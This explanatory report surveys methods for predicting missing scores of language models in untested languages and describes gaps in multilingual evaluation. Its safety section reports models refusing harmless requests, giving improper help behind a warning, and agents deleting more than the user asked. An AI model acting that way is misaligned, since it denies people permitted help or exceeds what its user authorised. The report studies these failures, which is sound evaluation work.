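In recent studies, predictions of missing scores have typically been off by about 4 to 12 points. But researchers could check predictions only where a real score existed, so nobody knows how accurate they are for languages without any tests.

A prediction needs no test items in the language, unlike a machine-translated test. In *Predicting the Performance of Multilingual NLP Models* (2021), Srinivasan, Sitaram and colleagues proposed training a predictor on a model's scores in languages that have tests and using it to estimate the missing scores. The predictor filled gaps well in languages that already had some scores, but they thought it might need improvement for new languages. *Beyond Static Models and Test Sets* (2022) argues that such estimates would let people compare models across many more languages and decide where to collect data.

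### What the predictions use

Most methods use some combination of the amount of text in a language, its similarity to other languages and the scores of related models.

The amount of text available in a language is usually the best predictor of a model's score in it. Enevoldsen, Herchert and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual GSM-Symbolic*, tested current open models on school maths problems in 15 languages and counted each language's pages in Common Crawl. They estimate that a model that solves half the problems in one language would solve about 68% in a language one standard deviation higher on a logarithmic scale of page counts. In a language one standard deviation further from English in its grammar, it would solve about 44%. In *Evaluating Metalinguistic Knowledge in Large Language Models across the World's Languages* (2026), which tested what models know about the grammar of many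 languages, data availability was also the best predictor of accuracy. Similarity to English came second, and language family added very little.

Researchers usually measure the similarity between languages with URIEL, a database of language features such as grammar, sounds, family and location. The software lang2vec turns those features into lists of numbers. Here is a simplified example with three features of grammar.

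| Feature | English | Yoruba | Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|
| The verb comes before the object | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Words like "in" come before the noun | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Adjectives come before the noun | 1 | 0 | 1 |

A common measure is cosine distance, which is 0 when two lists point in the same direction. For these features, it gives

English to Yoruba: 1 − 2 ÷ (√3 × √2) = 0.18

English to Hindi: 1 − 1 ÷ (√3 × √1) = 0.42

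Yoruba is closer to English than Hindi is by this measure, but models usually do better in Hindi, which has far more text online. Distance from English is therefore of limited use for predicting a score without some measure of how much text each language has.

Missing data makes the distances less reliable. According to *A Reproducibility Study on Quantifying Language Similarity* (2024), URIEL replaces missing values with 0 when it calculates distances. If the database lacked the second feature for Yoruba, the distance from English to Yoruba would rise from 0.18 to 0.42, the same as for Hindi. *URIEL+* (2024), which improves the database, reports that URIEL offered distances for 4,005 languages but had data for only 2,724. The gaps mostly affect low-resource languages, for which people most need predictions.

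Studies disagree about how much these distances help. *Language Distances are Practical for Equitable Cross-Lingual Transfer* (2026) cites large-scale evidence that they predict how well a skill carries over from one language to another. *Model-Based Ranking of Source Languages for Zero-Shot Cross-Lingual Transfer* (2025) criticizes the distances for being the same for every model, even though models differ in how they represent a language internally. For example, a model that can't process a language's script will do badly in that language even if its grammar is close to that of English.

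Scores from related models can supply some of this missing information. *ProxyLM* (Anugraha, Winata and colleagues, 2024) used the scores of smaller models, which were up to 37 times faster to fine-tune, to predict how well large models would do after fine-tuning. But the smaller models have to be scored on the test too, so the method saves computing time when a test exists but can't supply a score for Tigrinya if nobody has written the test.

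### From ranking languages to filling in a table

LangRank, an early system from *Choosing Transfer Languages for Cross-Lingual Learning* (2019), ranked possible training languages by how much they were likely to help a model in a given low-resource language. *Predicting Performance for Natural Language Processing Tasks* (2020) introduced NLPerf, which used regression on the records of past experiments to predict the score itself.

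Schram, Beck and Cohn (2023), in *Performance Prediction via Bayesian Matrix Factorisation for Multilingual Natural Language Processing Tasks*, instead treated the scores as a table with gaps. They borrowed matrix factorisation from recommender systems, which use it to guess how someone would rate a film they haven't seen. Applied to the grid of tasks, models and languages, the formula is

score = mean + model effect + language effect + task effect + interaction.

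- The mean is the average score across the whole grid.
- The model effect is how far the model scores above or below that average overall.
- The language effect is how much higher or lower scores tend to be in that language.
- The task effect is the same for the task.
- The interaction is whatever remains, such as a model's unusual strength in Yoruba.

The first four terms are simple to estimate if the grid has enough scores. To estimate the interaction between models and languages, matrix factorisation gives each model and each language a short list of numbers. It multiplies the two lists item by item and adds up the results, and it chooses the numbers that best reproduce the known scores. (Schram and colleagues applied this to pairs of languages, such as the two sides of a translation, and also added features of the languages and datasets.)

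### A worked example

Suppose two models have taken the same test, but nobody has run model B in Yoruba.

| Model | English | Hindi | Yoruba |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 80 | 55 |
| B | 85 | 75 | ? |

Model B is five points behind in both English and Hindi, so the simplest guess for Yoruba is 55 − 5 = 50. The formula gives the same answer. With a single task, the task effect is zero, and the values that fit all five known scores are a mean of 72.5, an effect of −2.5 for model B and an effect of −20 for Yoruba. If the interaction is also zero, the prediction is

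72.5 − 2.5 − 20 + 0 + 0 = 50.

But suppose model B's developers trained it on much more Yoruba text and its real score is 65. The interaction is then +15, which could not have been predicted from the five known scores. A score for model B on another Yoruba task would help, as would knowing how much Yoruba text it was trained on, though developers of closed models rarely disclose that.

The prediction also depends on the scale. Many methods convert percentages to log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of right answers to wrong ones. Model B trails model A by an average of 0.38 on that scale, so its predicted score for Yoruba is about 46 instead of 50. The conversion also prevents predictions below 0 or above 100. If model A scored 3 in another language, subtracting five points would give model B −2, while using log-odds would give it about 2.

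### How large are the errors?

Researchers usually test a predictor by hiding some known scores and comparing its predictions with them. Hiding scattered scores makes the test easy, because the predictor still has other scores for the same language. Hiding every score in a language is closer to the situation of a language with no tests. The table shows how much the choice of what to hide matters. Its errors are root-mean-square errors, which give large misses more weight than a plain average does, and each row has its own metric.

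| What was predicted | Method | Scattered cells hidden | Whole language hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical analysis (Schram and colleagues) | NLPerf | 6.2 | 10.6 |
| Grammatical analysis (Schram and colleagues) | Matrix factorisation with added features | 2.3 | 6.8 |
| Translation between Indonesian languages (Anugraha and colleagues) | Language and dataset features | 1.1 | 8.3 |
| Translation between Indonesian languages (Anugraha and colleagues) | The same plus four proxy models | 1.6 | 3.8 |
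| Recognising what a user wants (Anugraha and colleagues) | Language and dataset features | 7.6 | 15.7 |
| Recognising what a user wants (Anugraha and colleagues) | The same plus three proxy models | 6.1 | 11.1 |

The errors grow in every row, in one case more than sevenfold. A study that hides only scattered cells therefore makes its method look much more accurate than it would be in a new language. Proxy models limit the increase, but only because they have been tested in the hidden language.

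The Bayesian version of matrix factorisation gives a range as well as a single prediction. Schram and colleagues found that the ranges were wider for language pairs with few related scores, but some real scores still fell outside them. When the team hid all the scores for a target language, the Bayesian version had an error of 10.7, compared with 6.8 for the simpler version.

These studies used older models or models fine-tuned for a single task. The best evidence on current models comes from Enevoldsen and colleagues, who hid each of their 15 languages in turn and predicted each model's score in it. Their predictions were off by a mean of 6.0 points, 39% less than the error of almost 10 points from using a simple average.

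The amount of text, grammatical distance and other language features explained 92% of the differences in average difficulty between languages (the language effect in the formula). But they explained only 23% of the differences in how particular models did in particular languages, once overall strength and difficulty were taken into account (the interaction). The largest error was for Apertus-70B, an open Swiss model, which scored 23% in English, where its size and the language's features implied 75%. The model may have failed to put its answers in the required form, since the test counts unreadable answers as wrong, but the formula could not have predicted that either.

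The interaction may matter less in translation. *The Interlingua Hypothesis* (2026) found that two models' translation scores for pairs drawn from 18 languages depended on how good the model was in each language separately. Adding a term for the combination of the two languages made no significant difference.

Enevoldsen and colleagues reduced the average prediction error from 6.0 to 4.2 points by adding results from just ten problem templates in the hidden language. Ten short maths problems take very little work to translate and check, so a team that can find even one or two speakers of a language need not rely on prediction alone.

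Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, found something similar for benchmarks in general. Their table covered 84 models and 133 benchmarks, mostly in subjects such as coding and maths, with scores in 23.3% of the cells. Matrix factorisation with two numbers per model recovered hidden scores with a median error of 4.6 points. When two models' real scores were at least five points apart, the method ranked them correctly 92.1% of the time. For newly released models, the median error was 9.2 points with one known score and 4.8 with five.

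Zeng and Papailiopoulos found that predictions were better when a benchmark had many known scores and another benchmark gave similar results. Their findings are encouraging about models but provide little evidence about low-resource languages, because a language with only one translation dataset can't meet both conditions as a well-tested language can.

### LITMUS (Re)Agent

All these methods need scores already arranged in a table, but many scores are scattered across research papers. LITMUS (Re)Agent, which Mittal and colleagues released in April 2026, searches those papers and predicts the missing score from what it finds.

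The system consists of several GPT-4.1 agents. One agent breaks a question about, say, GPT-4o's translation into Nepali into several hypotheses. A separate group of agents investigates each hypothesis by searching papers, consulting notes on multilingual evaluation, and writing code for regressions with lang2vec features. Other agents drop redundant hypotheses and combine the results into an answer with citations.

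To test whether a missing score can be predicted, Mittal and colleagues wrote 1,500 questions about published results, with 250 for each of six tasks (code generation, maths, question answering, classification, summarisation and translation). Half ask for a score, and half ask which model or language does best. The team took the correct answers from a full collection of papers but let the systems search only a reduced one. They created five scenarios with different evidence by changing which papers they removed.

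| Evidence in the papers | Average error, LITMUS (Re)Agent | Average error, GPT-4.1 | Best model or language named correctly, LITMUS (Re)Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same language, same model family | 9.4 | 14.5 | 29.3% |
| Same language, other models | 10.3 | 16.0 | 14.7% |
| Similar language, same model family | 9.0 | 15.4 | 33.3% |
| Only distant languages, same model family | 11.7 | 19.1 | 13.8% |
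| Other languages, other models | 11.9 | 17.7 | 16.6% |
| All questions | 10.4 | 16.5 | 21.6% |

The errors are mean absolute errors on a scale of 0 to 100. "Similar" means that the language pair is among the closest 10% by cosine distance. GPT-4.1 received the available evidence and answered in a single step, without tools. The next table compares all six systems.

| System | Description | Average error | Comparative questions correct |
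|---|---|---|---|
| LITMUS (Re)Agent | Separate groups of agents for each hypothesis | 10.4 | 21.6% |
| LITMUS++ | Its predecessor, with fewer resources | 12.7 | 15.1% |
| Single Agent | One agent with search and code tools | 14.5 | 20.1% |
| ThoughtAgent | One group of agents, without separate hypotheses | 15.1 | 15.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | One answer from the evidence provided | 16.5 | 15.9% |
| Magentic-One | A general-purpose team of agents | 17.2 | 10.0% |

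These figures come from the paper's tables, which its text sometimes contradicts. The text gives the Single Agent's accuracy as 18.9%, not 20.1%. According to the text, LITMUS (Re)Agent had the lowest error on four of the six tasks. That matches the paper's detailed table, but in the main table it had the lowest error on only three, because the Single Agent did better on summarisation. LITMUS (Re)Agent's error on summarisation is 6.5 in the detailed table and 5.1 in the main one.

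Most of LITMUS (Re)Agent's advantage over GPT-4.1 comes from code generation, where its average error was 14.2 and GPT-4.1's was 39.8. Without that task, and with the other five weighted equally, the errors are 9.7 and 10.6. The elaborate system was therefore only slightly better on most tasks, and it was worse on maths (20.0 against 18.2).

Mittal and colleagues did not compare the six systems with a simple formula like the one above, so it is unclear whether agents predict scores better than an ordinary regression would. All six systems rely on GPT-4.1, which may have reproduced some of the answers from its training data. The team could not prevent this by restricting what the systems searched. When Zeng and Papailiopoulos had GPT-5.5 predict scores, its median error was 3.5 points with model and benchmark names visible and 4.7 with the names hidden.

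The comparative questions were much harder. LITMUS (Re)Agent named the best model or language in about one case in five, and its small lead over the Single Agent could be due to chance. Several candidates may score within a few points of one another, so errors of ten points can easily put the wrong one first. Accuracy also varied by task, from 55.3% in code generation to 8.0% in question answering.

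LITMUS (Re)Agent's answers look more reliable than they are. An LLM judge rated the plausibility of its predictions 4.6 out of 5, although its code ran successfully in only 30.6% of conversations, or 54.6% with retries. In a small study, eight people predicted code generation scores with ordinary chatbots and then with LITMUS (Re)Agent. They said they would be very surprised to be wrong by five points in 7.5% of answers with the chatbots and 25.7% with LITMUS (Re)Agent. Mittal and colleagues describe this as better calibration, but they don't report how accurate the participants' predictions were. The system's average error on code generation was 14.2 points, so people should expect to be wrong by more than five points fairly often.

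### Why didn't direct evidence help more?

LITMUS (Re)Agent had a lower error with evidence from a similar language (9.0) than with evidence from the language itself (9.4). This seems odd because, with direct evidence, it should have been able to look up the answer and make almost no error.

Mittal and colleagues suggest that results from a similar language can be cleaner than direct ones. Direct scores may come from papers with different test conditions, whereas scores from one paper that tested many languages in the same way are more consistent. The benchmark also counts models from the same family as the "same model", so a system might find a score for an older or smaller version. It might also miss the right paper.

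The difference of 0.4 points is too small to show that similar languages are better evidence. If we weight the six tasks equally, direct evidence has a slightly lower average error, at 9.3 against 9.4. Five of the six systems had lower errors with the similar language, but all six answered the same questions, and the questions in the similar-language scenario may have been easier.

The 9.4 is the more informative number because it suggests that one published score can be a poor guide to another for the same language and model family, though some of the 9.4 must come from failures of the system. If so, part of the error in any prediction comes from disagreement among the published scores, and a better formula would not remove it.

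### The empty cells are not a random sample

The main statistical objection is that the missing scores may differ systematically from the known ones. A method trained on known scores works well on missing ones if the two groups are alike, as they would be if scores were missing at random. But researchers tend to test languages with more text, more speakers online and an active research community, and developers may leave out results that look bad.

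Suppose six languages have the same amount of web text. For three of them, researchers have built tests and produced good training data, and a model scores 60, 62 and 64. The other three have no tests or good training data, and the model would score 45, 47 and 49 if anyone tested it. A predictor fitted only to the first three scores will estimate about 62 for each of the others, which is 15 points too high on average.

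The usual check, which hides each known score in turn and predicts it from the others, would not reveal this. With these three scores, the predictions would be off by three, zero and three points. The researchers would report an average error of two points, but the method is off by 15 points in the languages where they plan to use it.

The size of the problem in practice is unknown. Choenni and colleagues' machine-translated tests suggested that existing benchmarks favour easier low-resource languages, although translation errors may explain part of that result. Anugraha and colleagues, however, found that their prediction errors for one translation model were fairly stable across resource classes. Their predictor also still did much better than older methods when they trained it on languages the model had seen and tested it on languages the model had not seen. But tests existed in all those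 languages, and the proxy models already had scores on them.

The other studies have the same limitation. Enevoldsen and colleagues chose a varied set of languages, but none is African, and the smallest is Icelandic, which has a strong presence on the web. Zeng and Papailiopoulos acknowledge that popular models and benchmarks are overrepresented in their data, which violates an assumption behind the standard guarantees for matrix completion. They also removed models with fewer than 15 scores and benchmarks with fewer than eight, so they measured their errors on the better-documented part of the table. Even the hardest questions for LITMUS (Re)Agent concern cells that someone has tested, because a prediction can't be checked without a measured score.

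To find out how accurate predictions are for untested languages, researchers would need to pick some of those languages at random, build small tests in them and compare the actual scores with the predicted ones. If the errors were similar to those in tested languages, people could trust predictions for the remaining languages much more. Collecting more data from languages that already have tests will not solve this problem.

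Until then, the researchers' advice seems right. Mittal and colleagues intend their system for planning evaluations and setting priorities, and say it should not replace direct testing when the stakes are high. Zeng and Papailiopoulos point out that running a benchmark also shows where a model fails, which a predicted score can't do. Enevoldsen and colleagues warn that good results on school maths are not evidence that a model is usable in a language.

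Predictions are also limited to abilities that people have measured often enough for a predictor to learn from. None of the questions for LITMUS (Re)Agent cover dialogue or safety. A predictor of safety in low-resource languages would have very little data, because most of these languages have no safety test.

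## What do the gaps leave unmeasured?

When a score is missing, the model's performance is unknown. A model with no score in Tigrinya, for example, may write it well or hardly at all. People often assume that the model does about as well as in English, or somewhat worse. Recent studies can be used to check that assumption for some abilities, though mostly in languages with plenty of text. They show that English scores predict the strongest models' school maths results in other languages well, but are a poor guide to spoken conversation in Japanese.

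### Reasoning and code

The best evidence that the gap in performance between languages can close comes from school maths. On the corrected version of MGSM, the gap mostly disappeared for the strongest models, but some smaller ones still did much worse in Swahili than in English.

The differences can be much larger on harder questions. For example, Qwen3-32B scores very low in Zulu on MMLU-ProX, but the score doesn't show which step failed. The model may reason as well in Zulu as in other languages but misread the question.

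Code is easier to test across languages than most abilities, because only the instructions need translating. The checks that a program has to pass are the same in every language. BenchMAX has coding tasks in 17 languages, but the languages of classes 0 and 1 have hardly any. A well-specified exercise is also easier to follow than a real request. A shop owner, for example, might describe a stock-keeping program in a mixture of Hausa and English and leave out many of the details.

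### Agents that use tools over many steps

An agent has to understand a request, find information, act on it in the right order and report back, so it has more chances to go wrong than a model answering an exam question. *OmnilingualGAIA2* (Caciolai, Huguet Cabot and colleagues, 2026) tested seven agents in English and ten other languages, including Turkish, Mandarin, Japanese and Indonesian. The team works at Meta, which also built the original English test.

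Each agent controls an invented person's simulated phone, which has email, a calendar and other apps. The agent might have to find a message, move an appointment and tell somebody about the change. A program compares the agent's actions with the correct ones, and an LLM judge checks any text the agent wrote.

The team machine-translated the tasks and the phone's contents into the ten languages. They kept a table of names and terms so that the same person or event had the same name everywhere. Without it, a task could mention a contact who was not in the address book. They also checked the judge against human verdicts, and agreement on the cases it decided was high in every language (kappa of 0.89 to 0.97).

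A task counted as solved if at least one of three attempts succeeded. All seven agents did worse outside English. The average gap was 8.8 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 9.1 for Claude Opus 4.7 and 18.4 for the open model Qwen 3.6 35B-A3B. Extra attempts didn't help most agents, because they failed the same tasks every time. Larger Qwen models did not have smaller gaps, and more reasoning effort hardly reduced the gap.

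A model can have a small gap between English and other languages without scoring well in either. Gemini had the smallest gap but the lowest scores of the three leading closed models, in English and in the other languages. The English ranking could also mislead, since the open model Kimi 2.6 scored higher than Gemini in English but lower in the other languages.

Caciolai and colleagues then examined why agents failed tasks that they had solved in English. They attribute 55% of the gap to the agents, 35% to translation errors and 10% to the program and judge that marked the results. If these shares hold for every agent, which is unlikely to be exactly true, the part of the gap that agents themselves caused is

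8.8 × 0.55 = 4.8 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and

18.4 × 0.55 = 10.1 points for Qwen 3.6 35B-A3B.

They also estimate that translation errors affected at most 6.4% of task-language combinations. This is consistent with the 35%, because the whole gap is only 9 to 18 points, so a few broken tasks can account for much of it. LILT, which sells translation services, reached a similar conclusion with its own agent test. Success rates rose considerably after people corrected the translations by hand, though a gap with English remained.

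The losses came mostly from coordinating tools and from the final answer, and hardly at all from calculation. This matches the results in school maths. In languages other than English, agents also looked up information more often and made changes less often, which may reflect greater uncertainty about what the user wanted.

*OmnilingualGAIA2* translates everything at once, so it is hard to tell which part of the task lowers scores. *SEATauBench* (2026), a customer service test in Southeast Asian languages, changes the language of one part at a time. In one version, the user and the agent talk in the local language while the tools, rules and database stay in English. In another, only the descriptions of the tools are in the local language, and the conversation is in English. If scores dropped only in the first version, the conversation would be the likely cause, although the simulated user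 may also behave differently in another language.

Caciolai and colleagues also list MASSIVE-Agents, which covers 52 languages but only tests whether a model calls the right function, a much smaller task than managing someone's calendar. Long tasks in low-resource languages remain almost entirely unmeasured. The same is true of work on local websites and services, because the simulated phone holds the same translated emails and appointments in every language.

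### Speech

Speech matters most for people who rarely write their language, and a good text score doesn't show that a model can understand them when they speak. The widest speech test, *mSTEB* (Beyene, Verma and colleagues, 2025), assembled existing human-made data for five tasks in about 100 languages and evaluated three models on it.

They scored transcription by character error rate, which is the number of characters someone would have to insert, delete or replace to correct the transcript, divided by the length of the correct version. If a Swahili speaker says *nilimwona* and the model writes *nilimuona*, one character in nine differs, so the error rate is 11%, even though people use both spellings. The table shows the average error rates for two of the models in six of the eight regions. It also shows their accuracy on four-option questions about a spoken passage, where guessing would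 give 25%.

| Region | Transcription errors, GPT-4o Audio | Transcription errors, Gemini 2.0 Flash | Questions correct, GPT-4o Audio | Questions correct, Gemini 2.0 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Western, northern and southern Europe | 12.4% | 7.3% | 74.3% | 81.7% |
| Eastern Europe | 12.0% | 9.9% | 74.0% | 82.1% |
| East Asia | 23.2% | 13.9% | 70.0% | 77.3% |
| South Asia | 35.1% | 7.7% | 62.2% | 71.5% |
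| Americas and Oceania | 31.7% | 19.5% | 45.6% | 50.9% |
| Africa | 60.1% | 18.0% | 45.6% | 55.5% |

The two models are five points apart on transcription in western Europe but 42 points apart in Africa. Someone who compared them in English or French would see little reason to prefer one, but for a Hausa or Zulu speaker the choice might determine whether the product works at all. Gemini also failed to identify the language in almost a third of the African clips, and an assistant that misidentifies the language will probably get everything after that wrong.

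Both models date from around the end of 2024, so current ones probably do better. The recordings are also easier to follow than real speech, in which a caller might hesitate, start again or talk over a crying child. Each recorded sentence was translated from English Wikipedia and read aloud by up to three people.

Voice agents, which hold a spoken conversation to complete a task, perform unevenly even across major languages. *τ-Multilingual* (Ray, dos Santos Paiva and colleagues, 2026) ran 4,500 simulated calls in which both sides could speak at the same time. Across five voice systems, task completion in Spanish, Brazilian Portuguese and Hindi stayed within 3.2 points of English, but it was 8.4 points lower in Mandarin and 14.7 points lower in Korean. The agents failed to respond more often in Korean and interrupted more in Mandarin.

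ServiceNow, a business software company, published a multilingual version of its voice test on 2 December 2026 in the post *EVA-Bench Goes Multilingual* (Bogavelli, 2026). The figures here are from *EVA-Bench devient multilingue* (2026), Le Fil IA's machine-written French summary of the post. Six voice agents handled 213 workplace scenarios in nine languages. The scenarios, described in ServiceNow's *EVA-Bench Data 2.0*, involve 121 tools and more than 35 kinds of procedure. The company adapted the scenarios to each language but kept the tasks and business rules the same.

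All six agents did worse in other languages than in English. On a first attempt, accuracy was on average 17 points lower and conversation quality 11 points lower. Accuracy dropped by only 6 points in German, but by 26 in Korean and 35 in Japanese. Performance was significantly worse in 153 of 384 comparisons with English, which means that many of the differences were small or too uncertain to count.

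The ranking changed as well. Cartesia's agent scored 0.86 in English and 0.32 in Japanese, where Gemini 3.8 Live did best with 0.50. The summary also reports that Cartesia's agent succeeded in 86% of the scenarios in English but in only 7% of them in all nine languages. This sounds worse than it is, because success in all nine is a strict condition. An agent that succeeded 80% of the time in each language, independently, would manage it in

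0.8⁹ = 0.13,

or 13% of scenarios, and no agent in the test exceeded 12%.

A company that reports on its own benchmark has some interest in striking results, but the agents named in the summary are other companies' products. The large drop in Korean is also consistent with what Ray and colleagues found. Some of the drop could still come from the tests, since the simulated callers also have to speak natural Korean.

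Many speech models have no score outside English. Speko's *The Router for Voice AI* lists 23 speech-to-text and text-to-speech models, 11 of them measured only in English. It also finds that four models come first across nine languages. Speko benefits from this finding because it sells a service that picks a model for each language, but ServiceNow's results are consistent with it.

### Long-form writing and instructions

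Few tests outside well-resourced languages measure how well a model writes longer texts, and most of those start from English prompts. A model can solve a maths problem in Swahili by giving only the right number. To write a letter to a landlord, it has to produce several hundred words in a suitable tone, and a reader will notice its mistakes.

MUG-Eval, still the closest thing to a broad measurement, tests whether two copies of a model can communicate with each other in 30 languages. GPT-4o did worse in low-resource languages than in high-resource ones. Because the test only measures whether the copies can communicate, a text that passes can still embarrass the person who sends it.

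A high task score can also hide poor language. In the calls that Ray and colleagues ran, Grok completed the most tasks but scored lowest on the quality of what it said. If the quality score reflects what callers notice, people who chose Grok for its task score would have picked the agent whose speech their customers liked least.

The linguists who inspected the agents' work for Caciolai and colleagues found that instruction following also depends on language. English marks whether a noun is singular or plural and uses "the" and "a", while Mandarin, Japanese and Indonesian often do neither. The Indonesian phrase *hapus email dari Budi*, for instance, can mean "delete the email from Budi" or "delete emails from Budi". Agents that missed such distinctions sometimes did far more than the user had asked, and these were among the most serious errors.

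The linguists count these as failures of the agent, though one could also blame the translation, which dropped information that was in the English. The agent deserves part of the blame, since a careful assistant would ask which emails the user meant, but the line between the 55% and the 35% is less clear than it looks from the numbers.

Almost no tests of instruction following exist for class 0 languages. It is unknown whether a model can write a readable page in most of these languages, and finding out would require native readers because LLM judges are unreliable in them.

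### Factual errors

A model may state a fact correctly in one language and get it wrong in another. In 23 audits in September 2026, Policy Genome's *Narrative Monitor* put the same political questions to several models in different languages. When asked why Romania had annulled the first round of its 2024 presidential election, Qwen3.7 Plus confirmed the annulment in Russian but denied in English and Romanian that it had happened. It did so in two of three test rounds, without web search.

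With search, Russian state or state-linked media also appeared among the results for 14 of 98 answers in Russian and none of the 98 matching answers in English. The models may not have used those pages, but a reader who checks the sources would see different ones in each language.

The audits confirmed no meaningful difference between languages for any of seven models on two questions about US elections. Policy Genome points out that a model can repeat the same mistake in every language, so agreement between languages does not prove that an answer is right. In the Romanian case, the English answer was one of the wrong ones, so a test in English would have underrated how well the model could answer in Russian.

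These audits select politically sensitive questions and mostly use major European languages, so they can't measure how often models make false statements in ordinary use. For lower-resourced languages, the best evidence comes from the notes of human annotators. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of two models in ten languages, in which annotators saw more invented or meaningless text in Farsi, Telugu and Swahili. When asked in Telugu whether a man in Yokohama was somebody's biological parent, one model answered in incomprehensible Telugu, then switched to English to describe where a Hollywood actress lives.

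The annotators did not measure how often this happened, and both models date from 2024. A current model might make such errors very rarely in Telugu. Nobody has published an error rate that would show whether it does, and LLM judges miss too many false statements to be used to measure one.

### Local knowledge

Comparing a model's local knowledge with its English score is harder because the English test usually covers other places. To find out what a model knows about Kano or Chiapas, someone has to write questions about them.

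Several projects do this, including IndQA and INCLUDE. Uppadhyay and colleagues also name CulturalBench, Samiksha in India, and TUMLU, a test for Turkic languages. They note that native tests such as MasakhaNER for African languages and AmericasNLI for indigenous languages of the Americas have given substantially different results from translated ones. In their audit, sub-Saharan Africa and South Asia have the highest shares of culturally grounded tests, ahead of Europe.

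A model may still score low on such a test either because it lacks the knowledge or because it fails to use what it has in that language. Asking each question in both English and the local language would distinguish the two causes. If a model can explain a Yoruba naming ceremony in English but not in Yoruba, training it on more Yoruba text about other subjects might fix the problem. A model that fails in both languages needs to learn about the ceremony.

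Even this comparison doesn't measure everything that matters. In one of Policy Genome's audits, Grok 4.6 called a French political party pro-Russian when asked in Ukrainian. When asked in French, it used a narrower meaning of "pro-Russian" and rejected the label. Both answers acknowledged the party's ties to Russia. Two informed people might disagree in the same way, and a test with a single correct answer can't account for such a disagreement.

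### Dialects and mixed languages

Most tests treat a language as having one spelling and one way of speaking. This fits Cantonese badly, because it has over 85 million native speakers but no standard written form, and people write it in either traditional or simplified characters. Canada's AI safety institute, which contributed the Cantonese part of the report by Vij and colleagues, had to choose a variety before writing a test, and it chose Hong Kong usage in traditional characters.

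The translator then had to correct the machine translation heavily because it kept switching to Mandarin. Cantonese was not listed as a supported language for either model. The institute also cites 2025 research that found differences of around 20% between models' performance in Cantonese and English. A good Mandarin score is therefore weak evidence of good performance in Cantonese, even though the two share many words and a grid might list both under "Chinese".

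Models mix languages when they shouldn't. Annotators saw mixed-language answers in eight of the ten languages tested, all except English and French. In Malay and Cantonese, the models drifted into closely related languages, and a program that checks only the script could easily miss this.

Users also mix languages in ordinary conversation. IndQA includes Hinglish, but few other tests contain mixed questions. The transcription part of *mSTEB* specifies the language in advance, so it can't measure how a model handles a caller in Nairobi who starts in Swahili and finishes in English. Its text tests do include Jamaican Patois.

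Accents also cause errors within a single language. *EVA-Bench* (Bogavelli, Gauthier Melançon et al., 2026), the original version of ServiceNow's test, found that accents and background noise lowered voice agents' scores. A company that tests only with clear, standard speech will therefore overrate its agent, in English as well as in other languages. The effect of accents remains largely unmeasured in Bengali and Arabic, whose dialects differ far more than most varieties of English do.

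### Safety

A safety evaluation tests how a model responds to a set of requests. The model should decline a harmful request, such as one for help with a violent crime, or steer the user towards something harmless. If a request only sounds harmful, the model should help, and a refusal counts as a mistake. Some evaluations also test whether ordinary advice is safe, for example whether a model tells a parent when a child's fever needs a doctor.

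A safety evaluation needs both harmful and harmless requests. A model that refuses everything scores 100% on the harmful requests and 0% on the harmless ones. In a language it handles poorly, a model may refuse because it can't interpret the request, or it may answer with gibberish. A test made up only of harmful requests would rate that model as very safe.

Results in English may not carry over for several reasons. In their systematic review, *Safety of Large Language Models Beyond English*, Krasnodębska, Dziewulska and colleagues note that safety mechanisms may not generalise well to other languages. A model may also fail to understand a request. Finally, what counts as harmful depends on the place. For example, one prompt in the Cantonese test was meant to check respect for copyright using T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*. The annotators were judging by Canadian law, under which the poem's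 copyright had expired in 2016, so helping the user would have been legal.

The report by Vij and colleagues describes the most international test so far, a 2025 exercise by a network of AI safety institutes and government offices. Participants came from Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya, South Korea and the United Kingdom. Singapore's institute ran two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B, on up to 699 prompts in each of ten languages. The prompts covered five kinds of risk, including privacy, violent crime and intellectual property, and mixed risky requests with innocent ones. Native speakers checked the translations, and people at the participating institutes judged the answers.

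On average, 85.1% of one model's answers and 73.7% of the other's were judged acceptable. Safeguards have sometimes worked less well outside English, and on average they did here, although results in every language stayed within about 10 to 15 points of the English results. On privacy, though, English scored about 8 points lower than the best other language for one model and 14 points lower for the other. In Cantonese, where the test was much shorter, unacceptable answers were about as common as in English.

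The exercise also compared its human annotators with an LLM judge, and the two disagreed on 18.9% of the answers in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu and 10.6% in Mandarin. These rates are as large as the gaps between languages that the exercise was trying to measure, so a team using only the judge could not have trusted those measurements. The most common problem was an answer that began with a warning but then gave improper help, which the judge tended to accept because of the warning.

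Vij and colleagues present the results as indicative. Most languages had few annotators and a single run, and the models are now old. The exercise's method is more useful than its results, because evaluators could apply it to newer models. The network's next joint exercise, in July 2025, tested agents and included a strand on cybersecurity, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network* (2025).

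Other teams have focused on where the prompts come from. *LinguaSafe* (2025) combines translated prompts, prompts adapted to the local culture and prompts that originated in the language. This lets researchers check whether a model that handles translated requests well also handles requests phrased as local people would phrase them. *AraSafe* (Mubarak, Mohamed and Hawasly, 2025) goes further for a single language, with 12,000 harmful and harmless prompts that people wrote in Arabic. Two experts labelled each prompt.

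Pattnayak and Chowdhuri (2026), in *IndicSafe*, tested ten models in 12 languages of South Asia with 6,000 prompts about subjects such as caste, religion, health and politics. They report that results agreed across languages only 12.8% of the time. If this means that all 12 languages had to give the same result, it is less alarming than it looks. A model that gave its usual result 84% of the time in each language, independently, would agree with itself in all 12 only

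0.84¹² = 0.12,

or 12% of the time. Still, the share of answers rated safe varied by more than 17%, which is enough to matter to someone who relies on one figure for all of India.

Some evidence suggests that models can be safer in low-resource languages than in English. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (Koyejo, 2026) analysed 1.9 million responses in ten languages from 61 configurations of closed models. For 22 of those configurations, English was less safe than the low-resource languages. Native speakers confirmed that bad translations explained some of the most extreme differences. A developer who assumed that every low-resource language needed stricter filters might add needless refusals in languages where the model was already cautious.

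Most low-resource languages have no safety test, while English, French, German, Italian and Spanish each have 15,000 safety prompts in *LLMs Lost in Translation*, by Friedrich, Tedeschi and colleagues. Few developers report multilingual safety results. Safety tests that combine pictures with text, such as *Lingua-SafetyBench* (2026), are newer still.

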